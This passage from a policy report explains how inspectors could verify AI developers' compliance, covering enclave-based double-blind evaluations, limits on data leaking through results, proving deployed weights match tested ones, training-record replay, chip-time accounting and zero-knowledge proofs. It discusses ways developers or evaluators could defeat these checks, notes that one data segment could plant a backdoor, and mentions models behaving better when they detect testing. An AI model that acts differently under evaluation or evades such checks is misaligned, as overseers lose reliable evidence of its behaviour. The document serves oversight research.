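Trade agreements can limit what governments demand from foreign developers. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, bars each government from requiring access to source code owned by a company from another member country, or to algorithms expressed in that code, as a condition of selling the software. Governments adopted such rules largely to stop countries from forcing foreign companies to hand over their technology.

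Under an exception in the agreement, regulators and courts can require a company to preserve source code and make it available for a specific investigation, inspection or court case, provided they protect it from unauthorised disclosure. Canada could therefore probably demand an American developer's training code after an accident. Its legal case would be weaker if it required every foreign developer to submit code before selling a model.

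The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement, has a similar clause, but it covers only mass-market software and exempts software for critical infrastructure. Neither agreement mentions model weights. Weights are produced by training, not written as code, so a regulator could argue that the clauses don't protect them. The programs that train a model and filter its data are plainly source code, and an inspector may need to read those too.

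The United States stopped supporting such clauses in global trade talks in 2023, partly to leave room for regulating technology companies. Governments negotiating new agreements could avoid the problem by extending the exception to routine inspections.

### Which violations inspectors could detect

The table compares five possible violations with the access that evaluators and officials had by December 2026:

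| Violation | Who might find it | What they would still need |
|---|---|---|
| A model explains how to make a nerve agent | Any evaluator who can question it | Enough time, and a version without safety filters |
| A developer plays down its own worrying results | METR at Anthropic, or the Commission through a demand for documents | Assurance that the documents are complete |
| A developer trains on forbidden data | The Commission, if it obtains the records | A way to search the data and confirm that nothing is missing |
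| A developer hides a large training run | Embedded evaluators who hear about it from staff | An independent measure of computing power |
| Customers get a different model from the one evaluators tested | Nobody reliably | Proof of which weights the servers are running |

Evaluators can find the first violation most easily because they can make the model produce the evidence. To find the others, they mostly depend on records and systems that the developer controls.

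Embedded evaluators can also learn from employees, whose accounts a developer can't easily edit. To hide something about a large training run, the developer would have to persuade all the many employees involved to keep quiet around the METR evaluators who share their office. That makes concealment riskier, especially if the law protects employees who speak up, but a small team could still train a model on forbidden data without the rest of the company knowing.

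## Testing model weights inside secure hardware

Evaluators usually test an AI model by sending questions to the developer's servers. This keeps the weights safe but lets the developer read the questions. If the questions get into the training data, even by accident, the next model may score well only because it was trained on the test. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. Some questions are also secret for other reasons. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) notes that a test of hacking skills may contain information that could harm national security if it leaked.

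The evaluator could ask for a copy of the weights instead, but the developer would have to trust her not to lose it. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading model's weights to keep a test secret. A secure enclave avoids this choice by holding the weights and the test questions on a machine where neither side can read the other's files.

### From approval to result

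The order varies a little between trials, but an evaluation goes roughly like this:

1. The two sides agree on the test program. They can develop it with a mock model and mock questions, and nothing runs until both have approved the code.
2. One side rents a machine with an enclave and starts it. That side can switch the enclave off, but it gets no other special powers.
3. The hardware computes a hash of each layer of software as it loads, and signs the hashes. Each side checks this attestation against the software it approved.
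4. The developer sends the encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
5. The program puts the questions to the model and releases the agreed result to one side or both.
6. The enclave shuts down and destroys its keys.

The chip creates the signature in step 3 using a secret number stored inside it. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The side doing the checking also supplies a fresh random number for the chip to sign, so the host can't pass off an old attestation as a new one.

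A hash is only useful if both sides know what the hashed software does. A reproducible build lets them find out, though Huawei struggled to meet that standard at Banbury. With a reproducible build, a single honest person can expose a substitution by rebuilding the software and publishing the mismatch.

The code can also be secret, since the program that runs a model reveals its architecture and the evaluator's grading program reveals what she is looking for. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, as long as software confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations. For instance, hidden code could multiply two numbers but not open a network connection. The other side can't see what the hidden code calculates, but it knows the code can't send anything out.

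This protects well against leaks but less well against cheating, because a developer could use only approved arithmetic and still run the model differently from how it runs for customers.

### Whom each side still has to trust

| Who | What they could do if they were dishonest or careless |
|---|---|
| Chip maker | Certify a fake enclave, which would expose both sides' files and could report any result |
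| Cloud operator | Read the files or fake the result, if the chip maker helped |
| Author of the output filter (the code that decides what may leave) | Let out more than the two sides agreed |
| Whoever checks the attestation | Accept the wrong software |

Trask and colleagues argue that the chip maker and the cloud operator would have to collude to break the enclave, which is unlikely when they are separate companies with reputations to protect. The chip maker has the more important role, because anyone who controls the certification keys could produce a valid attestation for any software without having the chip, as Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*.

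The designers of warhead inspections never settled whether the host or the inspector should build the measuring device. With an enclave, a third party, the chip maker, builds it. The chip maker sells the same chips and basic firmware to every customer, so a cloud operator can't install a special version of that firmware to cheat one evaluator.

That works less well between rival states. The main trials used chips from Intel, AMD and Nvidia, which are all American, and Gloria Z thinks a treaty probably couldn't rely only on chip makers from one country. Two governments could run the same test on chips from several makers, as *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) suggests. Results that all the systems confirmed would be harder to fake, because a cheat would have to break every system, but the weights would be easier to steal, because a thief would need to break only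 one.

The output filter is easier to deal with because it can be a short program that both sides read. But an attestation only proves that the enclave is running the code they approved, so any mistake they miss will still be there when the test runs.

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, warns that enclaves are very difficult to use securely and that users handling highly sensitive data must consider the whole supply chain of hardware and software. Enclaves also offer only limited protection against skilled attackers with physical access to the machine, so security depends partly on who owns the building where it is kept.

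### The trials so far

| | 2024 pilot | Attestable Audits, 2025 | Gemini evaluation, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| Questions | Five rows of a biology dataset | 500 from each of three standard tests | Unreleased questions about harmful content |
| Hardware | Nvidia H100 graphics chip on Microsoft's cloud | Ordinary processors on Amazon's cloud | Nvidia H100 graphics chip on Google's cloud |
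| Were the model and questions really secret? | No | No | Yes |

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for working with other organisations' secret data, ran the first trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Computation took 71 seconds of that, about 4%, and people spent the rest writing, reviewing and approving the code.

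Anyone could already download GPT-2 and the biology questions, so a leak would have done no harm. The pilot tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation, not whether the enclave would protect something valuable. The outside researcher could also see the model's architecture, which a developer would not accept for a secret model.

Schnabl and colleagues at Cambridge built their prototype to measure the cost. They compressed Llama's weights to four bits each so that the model would fit in the enclave, then ran it with and without protection:

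| | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed model in an enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Compressed model on ordinary processors | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Full model on a graphics chip | $0.12 | 202 |

Running the test in the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as running it on the same kind of processor without one. The paper gives an overhead of 21.7 times compared with a graphics chip, but that figure matches ordinary processors without an enclave. With the enclave, the test cost about 48 times as much as on a graphics chip. Most of the difference comes from using processors that are badly suited to AI, and Schnabl and colleagues expected that graphics chips with enclaves could cut the overhead to about five times.

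The enclave didn't noticeably change the model's answers. Inside it, the compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, between the 48.6% and 52.6% it scored on two unprotected machines.

### Gemini and the unreleased questions

In August 2026, Google announced the first evaluation with real secrets on both sides in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested the model first. It used questions that MLCommons, an industry group that writes AI tests, had kept in reserve and never shown to any model. The questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

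AVERI's staff decrypted the model's replies and graded them, so they got the same kind of evidence as an evaluator who questions a model over the internet. But here Google could see neither the questions nor the replies, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

The trial mainly tested whether AVERI and Singapore could keep their questions secret from Google. Google supplied both the model and the cloud, so the weights never had to leave its data centres. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether a developer could safely send weights to a machine that someone else controls.

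Even that protection had gaps, as Trask and colleagues acknowledge in their technical report. The evaluators could not inspect everything, because some of the code that ran Gemini was proprietary and removing it would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also could not exactly reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system, and Google's own services signed and checked the attestation. An evaluator who suspected Google of cheating would therefore have had to rely on Google for part of the evidence to the contrary.

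The arrangement was still better than sending the questions to an ordinary server. Google could no longer record the questions by accident and later train on them, which is probably the most common way for a test to leak. Google would have had to subvert a security product it sells to other companies to get the questions on purpose. A stricter trial could use a cloud that neither side owns and have the evaluator check the chip makers' signatures herself.

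Staff from Google, AVERI, Singapore's institute, OpenMined and MLCommons jointly wrote the technical report, which gives no scores. Outsiders can't tell how safe the model was, or whether it behaved in the enclave as it does for customers. The evaluators could have checked whether its behavior matched by asking it the same published questions in the enclave and through Google's normal service.

The model was also fairly old. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) dates from July 2025, and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026) shows that Google was testing a successor by March 2026. An older model is a sensible choice for a first attempt, but governments most want to test new models before release, when developers have little time for legal agreements and code reviews. Trask and colleagues say this work now delays such evaluations more than the computing does.

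More evaluations of this kind may follow. In March 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed to work with OpenMined on confidential testing, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) found a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in place.

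### Looking inside the model

A model's replies alone may not reveal a hidden ability, or dangerous knowledge that the developer tried to remove but only suppressed. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 proposal, would let evaluators study some of a model's internal signals inside an enclave. They would request the signals through a standard interface that never shows the weights, and a second set of controls would limit what they could take out. The proposal describes three ways to divide control of the system, so that developers could choose one they would accept. According to the proposal, the enclave hardware is ready for use, but the interface still needs to be built and tested.

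Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has tried part of a similar design using enclaves from the company Tinfoil. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, which McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) wrote for Tinfoil, reports that the test ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, on eight graphics chips. The enclave slowed ordinary questioning by 6.7%, and by 33.4% when the evaluators also recorded internal signals.

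The extra delay comes from the traffic between the main processor and the graphics chips. Normally the graphics chips replay a recorded list of instructions for each token. To copy out the internal signals, the software has to turn this off and send the instructions one at a time, with the enclave encrypting the traffic. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect that engineers could reduce the delay by turning off the recording only for the parts of the model under study.

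Pour Demain's test shows that evaluators can study a large model's internals in an enclave without unreasonable delay, since taking a third longer turns a three-day test into a four-day one. But Pour Demain was not trying to protect a developer's secret model from a hostile evaluator, so the test is not evidence that the controls on outgoing data would stop such an evaluator from extracting the model.

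### How much could leak through the results

Even if the enclave works perfectly, a dishonest evaluator could try to hide stolen information in the result. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each takes up two bytes:

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes

If the filter lets out a report of at most 1 megabyte, and the evaluator manages to fill the whole report with weights, she gets this share of the file:

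1 megabyte ÷ 2 terabytes = 1/2,000,000

At one report a day, she would need almost 5,500 years to collect the whole model. Even with the weights compressed to half a byte each, she would need 500,000 reports. A list of 1,000 pass or fail marks is safer still, because it takes up 125 bytes, enough for only 62 of the trillion uncompressed weights.

Internal signals reach the limit much sooner. If a model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 numbers per token, the signals for one token take up 2 megabytes. The signals for a million tokens would take up as much space as the weights, and they might help a rival reconstruct parts of the model. Evaluators should therefore analyse the signals inside the enclave and take out only a summary.

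Limiting the size of a report does little to protect know-how. A training recipe with 200 settings, each described in 20 characters, takes up 4 kilobytes, so a 1-megabyte report could hold it 250 times over. A description of an architecture may be just as short. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that learned 16 months' worth of improvements could match a model's performance using a quarter of the computing power.

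The filter has to restrict the report's content as well as its length to protect know-how. The two sides could agree on a form with one score for each type of harm and no room for free text. The developer could instead read each report before it is released, but it might hold back bad results by calling them trade secrets, and it might learn the test questions. A fixed form is less useful when evaluators find something unexpected, so they may need a way to ask for more information.

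Some information could leak without appearing in the report. McCann-Sayles and Verma note that even the size of the weights can be sensitive, and an evaluator might guess it from the number of chips the test requires.

Size limits don't protect the evaluator's questions well either. A thousand questions of 200 characters each take up 200 kilobytes, so a 1-megabyte report to the developer could contain all of them. Any result the developer gets should be very short. A single score out of 1,000 carries about ten bits of information, slightly more than one letter of a question.

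### How large a model fits

The H100 chip in the Gemini trial had 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with 2 terabytes of weights would fill 25 of these chips, with no room left for the calculations. The enclave would have to cover all the chips and encrypt the connections between them.

Researchers met in May 2026 to discuss how to check AI systems without exposing them. The organisers' summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), said enclaves were generally not yet practical for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Pour Demain's test, which Tinfoil described in June 2026, used a model fairly close to that size. Routine use lags behind that test. In 2026 slides, Google described analysing large numbers of texts in enclaves with a 4-billion-weight model on ordinary processors, and called models above 20 billion weights a significant challenge for that system.

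This limit will probably ease even if inspectors never ask for larger enclaves. Developers and cloud companies have a commercial reason to build them, because they want to sell private AI services to customers who don't trust them with their data.

### Proving that customers get the tested model

A developer could submit a cautious model for testing and give its customers a different one. Bucknall and colleagues point out that developers may be tempted to do this because the most useful model may not be the one that does best in a safety test. An attestation from the test only shows which model was in the enclave at the time.

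Schnabl and colleagues designed their system to close this gap. After the test, the enclave publishes a signed record of the model's hash, the test's hash and the score. Customers then use the model in a second enclave, which compares the hash of the model's weights with the one in the record and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed statement of which model produced it and how that model scored. A customer who received a dangerous answer could show a regulator that it came from a model that had passed the test.

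The same method deals with rounding, which changes the hash of the weights. In the Cambridge design, the developer rounds the weights inside an enclave, which signs a statement linking the original hash to the new one. The inspector then doesn't have to repeat the rounding, although she still has to decide whether a test of the rounded model is good evidence about the full one.

Companies are already building some of this for their own reasons. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's cloud runs language models in enclaves and publishes the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt (the model's standing instructions). Anthropic has published design principles for a similar service. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that the company has also committed to building a prototype that would prove that a model's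 answers came from a particular set of weights. Such proofs would help developers detect whether one of their own employees had tampered with a model.

Inspectors could also rerun a sample of past questions through the tested weights and compare the answers, which would avoid relying on enclaves for every answer. Small differences between chips can make answers vary even when the weights are the same, but a researcher at the May workshop presented a prototype that handles this variation. Zero-knowledge proofs are still slow but would remove the need to trust a chip maker. The workshop's summary described real-time proofs for the leading models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

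Any proof has to cover everything that affects the model's answers. If the hash includes the weights but not the system prompt or the safety filters, a developer could change the model's behaviour and still pass the check. Gloria Z thinks such omissions are perhaps the most likely way for these systems to fail. A model with the same weights may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested, and no hash would reveal this.

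An attestation also covers only one enclave. Gloria Z warns that the operator could start a second enclave on the same machine, running a different model, and the first could not detect it. Customers can protect themselves if their software rejects any answer without a valid signature, much as a web browser warns its user about an insecure site. But if the developer uses a model only internally, nobody outside the company would check its signatures. To find that model, inspectors would have to account for all the developer's chips.

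## Checking training records without handing them over

Hardware can attest to which weights a server is running, but not to how the developer made them. Inspectors need the training records for that. They may want to know how much computing power a training run used, what data went into it, and whether it produced the weights the developer now sells.

To train a model, a program repeatedly gives it a batch of data, measures its errors and changes its weights slightly. Yonadav Shavit pointed out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that the settings, the order of the data and the random seed (a number from which the program derives its random choices) almost completely determine the final weights. He called these records, together with copies of the weights saved during training, a training transcript.

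Anyone with the training transcript and enough chips can repeat the run, so a rival would want the transcript as much as the weights. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) noted that, for commercial reasons, developers may hesitate to reveal transcripts. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check a transcript without taking it out of the developer's building.

### Commit and replay

The simplest way is to repeat small parts of the training and see whether the results match:

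1. Before training, the developer commits to its code, settings, data and starting weights.
2. During training, it saves a checkpoint at the start of each segment (a fixed number of steps) and commits to that too. A hash tree can cover thousands of checkpoints with one published value.
3. The inspector picks segments at random.
4. An isolated machine at the developer's site loads the checkpoint and data for each chosen segment, reruns it, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.
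5. The machine reports only a match or a mismatch.

Suppose a training run has 100,000 equal segments and the inspector replays 300, which takes 0.3% of the original computing. The inspector has about a 95% chance of picking at least one falsified segment if the developer falsified 1% of them, but only a 0.3% chance if the developer falsified a single segment.

Whether that matters depends on the rule being checked. A developer that wanted to report half the computing power it used would have to falsify a large part of the record, but forbidden data takes up much less of it. In a run on 10 trillion tokens, each segment covers 100 million, about as much text as a thousand books. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) cites research which found that the number of samples needed to poison a model stays nearly constant as models grow, so one segment might be enough to plant a backdoor.

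The checkpoints take up a lot of space. One copy of the weights of Llama 3.1 405B is about 810 gigabytes, so 100,000 copies would fill 81 petabytes. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking scientists' training runs, avoids storing every checkpoint by drawing the sample as training proceeds. After each pass through the data, the scientist publishes the root of a hash tree, keeps the checkpoints for the segments drawn and deletes the rest. However, nobody can check a deleted segment if a suspicion arises later.

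Liu and Sharma built a faster version and tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. It records a fingerprint of the weights at every step and replays 1% of the steps during training. In their main tests, it slowed training by at most 19% and used at most 11% more memory. It detected nearly all the attacks that altered enough data to poison a model. But the simulated attacks spread the altered data evenly through the run. If an attacker put it all into one step, there would be only a 1% chance of that step being replayed.

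Their system also runs on the trainer's own computers. Part of the checking program's code is disguised to prevent tampering, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge or extract it. That may be good enough for researchers who want to show that they trained a model honestly. But a company with billions of dollars at stake could assign a team of engineers to break the disguise, so an inspector would want a separate machine.

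### What a replay leaves open

A matching replay shows that the developer used the data it committed to, but the data may still break a rule. Inspectors can check for violations separately, and a small AI model on the isolated machine could read all the data instead of a sample. Training on a word takes about three times as much computing as reading it, so a checking model a thousandth the size of the trained one could read everything with about one three-thousandth of the computing used for training.

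A developer might also train a model on forbidden data first and then declare the result as its starting weights, and every later segment would still replay correctly. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes how a developer can commit to its random seed in advance. The inspector's machine can then generate the starting weights from the seed to check that the declared weights contain no earlier training.

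Choi and colleagues also developed a test that doesn't repeat any training. For a short time after training on a text, a model predicts that text unusually well. If a checkpoint shows no such improvement on the data the developer says it was just trained on, the record is probably false. The test takes little computation, but Liu and Sharma found it unreliable when a developer used all the declared data and secretly added more.

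### Why an honest rerun may not match

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds that to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101.

AI chips do many additions at once, in an order that can vary from run to run. The order varies more if the inspector replays the training on a smaller machine than the developer's. Replaying 0.3% of a run that took 10 million chip-hours needs 30,000 chip-hours, or about five days on 256 chips. Those 256 chips would have to divide up work that the developer spread over thousands.

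One remedy is to allow small differences between the replayed weights and the committed ones. *SciCheck* measures this difference relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. If the limit is too tight, honest developers fail the test, but if it is too loose, a developer can hide small changes.

The other remedy is to fix the order of every addition so that the results match exactly. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang measured the slowdown in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), using a model with 7 billion weights and eight Nvidia H100 chips. Training slowed by 1.6% with passages of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2% with passages of 8,192. For one common way of splitting a model across chips, the available settings cut the speed of communication between the chips by 64% to 89%, and they suggest writing new software to handle it. Exact matching also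 seems possible across different kinds of chip, since *Verde* (2025) achieved it on several types of Nvidia chip by controlling the order of operations.

Even then, some honest segments would fail, because chips occasionally make mistakes without warning. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate 100 to 1,000 such errors in a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B. If each error spoiled a different segment out of 100,000, a sample of 300 would include 0.3 to 3 spoiled segments on average. At the upper end, an honest developer's record would look much like one in which 1% of the segments had been falsified.

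Inspectors would then have to examine the mismatch. Random errors should be scattered, while deliberate changes would probably follow some pattern, but nobody has developed a reliable test to separate them. An agreement that counts every fault as a violation will soon collapse, but the replays won't deter anyone if the developer can always blame a faulty chip. The two sides should at least agree beforehand on what happens after a mismatch, such as the developer showing the inspector more of the affected segment.

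### Who owns the isolated machine

The developer would worry that an inspector's machine might secretly transmit the weights, while the inspector would worry that a developer's machine might always report a match. Designers of warhead inspections have struggled with the same problem for decades. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes that each side bring its own computer.

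The inspector's computer and the developer's computer sit in a sealed area in the developer's data centre and receive the same files. Each reruns the work and produces a verdict, and nothing leaves the area unless the verdicts agree. The inspector's requests come in through a one-way link. Outgoing messages pass through optical splitters, which copy the light in a fibre, so both sides can see exactly what leaves. If the inspector's computer added stolen weights to its report, the developer would notice that the report differed from the one its own computer produced.

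Both sides have to agree that the splitters and one-way links are what they appear to be, but neither has to trust the other's chips. The splitters and links are much easier to check than chips because they contain no electronics that could run a hidden program. The developer also retransmits each message at a slightly altered time, so that the inspector's computer can't use the timing of messages to send information.

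The inspector's computer could still leak a small amount of information if it were rigged to disagree with the developer's, since each disagreement could signal one bit. Cankaya therefore proposes limiting the number of disagreements. Stealing a 2-terabyte model this way would take 16 trillion of them, so the weights are safe, but a short secret such as a training setting is less safe.

Cankaya's worked example checks a model's answer to a user, though the same computers could rerun a segment of training. Most of the parts are commercially available, but nobody is known to have built the whole system. The paper is a working draft and includes a request for experts to point out mistakes.

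### Accounting for chip time

A developer could pass every replay and still have trained another model that it never recorded. Inspectors can look for such a run by accounting for chip time, much as uranium inspectors account for material, because an hour of chip time used for one job can't also be used for another.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The declared jobs and recorded idle time add up to 6.9 million, leaving 300,000 unexplained. A training run that needs 10 million chip-hours would take almost three years if it used only the unexplained hours each month. Ten such data centres with the same gap could finish it in a little over three months if they worked together.

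The accounts are only as accurate as the estimate of how long each declared job should take. A developer could claim that its code was slow and use the spare time for something else. Replays help to expose this by showing how fast the declared code really runs. Power meters can show when chips are busy, but not easily what they are doing. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes only initial work on telling jobs apart by their power use, and lists evidence about training as a direction for future research.

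*Verifying International Agreements on AI* combines accounting with other evidence. It proposes six layers of inspection, each of which could in principle detect a violation without the others:

| Layer | What it contributes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Logs of what each chip did | Someone has to trust the chip's supplier |
| Network taps | Evidence of the data that chips exchange | Taps and methods of analysis still need development |
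| Power meters and other sensors, with replays | A check that declared jobs explain the total chip use | Estimates of how efficiently a job should run |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from people who know about a violation | They depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Evidence of secret data centres and runs | Other countries can't easily check it |

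The design makes cheating harder because one trick is unlikely to defeat all six layers. A developer that defeats the power meters still has to keep its engineers quiet. The three layers that depend on people could start soon, since they need no new technology. According to the report, states could probably get around the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems.

### Taps and chip counts

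Cankaya's network taps would copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of servers, compute hashes of it and send the inspector only the hashes. The developer stores the traffic, or what it needs to recreate it, and lists what each part contains. The inspector later picks some of the hashes, and the developer must put the matching traffic into the sealed area or fail the inspection.

This is stronger than asking for the developer's own records, because the inspector asks the developer to explain something that happened on the network. Shavit's proposal has the same advantage. Chips would occasionally log a snapshot of the weights they were working on, and the developer would have to produce a transcript that led to each snapshot. In both cases, the developer can't hide a run on monitored equipment by leaving it out of the records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted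 Processors* (2026), for which Cankaya is the contact author, presents a method for collecting such evidence.

Records of chip use and a few replays of training may be enough to enforce a cap on the size of training runs, because the cap limits only total computing power. Cankaya thinks that total is too little to inspect, since inspectors can learn almost nothing from it about what a model learned or what people use it for. This is true for rules about data or dangerous uses.

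Taps on a data centre's outside connections are fairly cheap, but they would miss most of the traffic in a training run, which stays on the connections between chips. Those connections are harder to tap because they carry far more data. Wherever the taps were, guards or cameras would be needed to stop anyone from connecting a cable around them.

None of this helps with chips that inspectors don't know about. A commenter raised this objection to Cankaya's proposal in the online discussion *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, and Cankaya agreed that hidden data centres were a very important problem but outside the scope of the design. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests tracking chips from the factory, because few companies make them. Inspectors could count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to check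 that no chips are removed. Countries could begin this immediately if they agreed to let the inspectors in.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast connections to each other and a slow one to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions, because text is a small amount of data, but it couldn't exchange data fast enough to take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors would not have to see any code. However, a developer might get around the limit by finding ways to train with less communication.

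Assessments differ on how soon this could work. Harack and colleagues conclude that inspectors could verify many international agreements without speculative advances, and some of them with existing hardware. Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of the methods they studied need years of research. Physical access can often replace missing technology, which helps reconcile the two views. Inspectors could start counting chips now if a government admitted them to its data centres, but remote inspection would have to wait.

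### Proofs that replace the replay

A zero-knowledge proof could show, without an isolated machine, that a training step was correct. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) sets out what such a proof should guarantee. Early systems worked only on simple or small models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system, needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image recognition model.

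The largest model for which anyone is known to have proved a training step is a language model with 13 billion weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that the system, VeriLoRA, took 122 to 249 seconds to prove each step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, roughly 1,000 times as long as the step itself. VeriLoRA covers fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains only a small addition to them, which is easier to prove than the training that creates a model.

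At the same ratio, proving every step of a $100 million training run would cost $100 billion. Proofs are slow partly because they use exact whole-number arithmetic, which AI chips are not designed for, and partly because they have to account for every intermediate result. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one fine-tuning step for a 7-billion-weight model used 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, about 200 times the size of the model.

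Another system can combine the proofs of separate steps into one proof for a whole fine-tuning run. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) says that such a proof would expose a developer that skipped a step, changed the settings or used data outside an approved set. Xia and colleagues report that proving each step takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds, so a run of 100,000 steps would take between 19 and 36 days to prove. Fine-tuning runs usually have far fewer steps, so the method is more practical than that example suggests.

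Liang and colleagues have the developer prove something about the finished model, which avoids the computation needed to prove how it was trained. The developer commits to the weights, the inspector then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. In tests on a 13-billion-weight model, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove. If the model predicts a forbidden document suspiciously well, it has probably memorised the document. But a model can learn from a document without memorising it, so a model that passes this test may still have been trained on the document.

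Another drawback for companies is that proofs of training have usually hidden the data and the weights but not the training procedure, which is often a trade secret too (*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, 2025).

### The June 2026 proposal

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, who work at a Paris policy institute and the Sorbonne, designed a system that would hide the procedure and cost much less. It has three sources of evidence:

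- The developer commits to a private specification of the training, along with the data and the starting weights. The specification describes every operation in a step and the order in which the model reads the data.
- Taps owned by the inspector hash the traffic between the machines during training. A cheaper version uses network cards that sign their own hashes.
- The developer's chips hash six intermediate results in each layer of the model at every step, and the developer publishes the hashes as it goes.

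When the inspector challenges a step, the developer reruns it on its own chips and feeds the intermediate results into a proof program. The program checks that these results match the published hashes and recalculates a random sample of them. It then produces a proof that the results follow the specification, and the inspector sees only that proof.

Sampling reduces the computation needed for a proof by a factor of roughly 100,000, which makes the system practical. A single operation may produce millions of numbers, and the program recalculates 4,605 of them. If 1% are wrong, the chance of missing every error is about 1 in 100 billion billion, but if only 0.01% are wrong, it rises to about 63%.

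The system produces three kinds of proof:

| Proof | When | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis proof | Before the main run | The developer's machines can carry out one full step as specified, on data the inspector picks |
| Step proof | Whenever the inspector asks | Part or all of a chosen step agrees with the specification, the hashes and the network traffic |
| Attestation of a limit | Throughout the run | A running total, such as computing power used, is still below the limit the developer declared |

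Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the cost of verifying a $100 million training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Making the training exactly repeatable would cost $1.6 million to $8.2 million, and hashing the intermediate results would cost another $0.5 million to $1.5 million. The proofs would add about $326,000, which would pay for 10,000 checks of single operations at $12 each, 600 checks of one or a few layers, and 10 proofs of a full step. Each full-step proof would take seven hours on 1,024 chips and cost about $14,000.

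If the run has 100,000 steps, each one costs about $1,000. A full proof of a step is therefore about 14 times as expensive as rerunning it. Proving 300 full steps would cost $4.2 million, compared with $300,000 for replaying them. For the extra money, any number of countries can check the result for themselves, and the developer doesn't have to put its secrets into a machine that inspectors helped to set up. If the two sides already trust an isolated machine, replay is better value.

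The proposal works best for checking limits on computing power. A developer that secretly trained on twice the declared data would have to use undeclared text for half its inputs. Each random check of an input would have a 50% chance of exposing the developer, so seven checks would catch it more than 99% of the time. If it trained for more steps than it declared, the taps would count too many exchanges between the machines. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that these checks would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

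These are estimates for a system that doesn't exist yet, and the assumed speed of the proof program may be optimistic. The hardest missing piece is a proof of backpropagation, the part of each step that works out how to change the weights. Nobody has produced one that covers a whole language model and uses the same arithmetic as the chips. The paper's target for a first demonstration is a model with a million weights, 405,000 times smaller than the one in the cost estimate, and failure at that size would force a redesign.

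The paper lists 13 unsolved problems and predicts a usable proof of concept within about three years. That timeline seems ambitious, even if AI tools speed up the work. The design also leaves out mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Developers of leading models rely heavily on both.

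### What a dishonest developer could still hide

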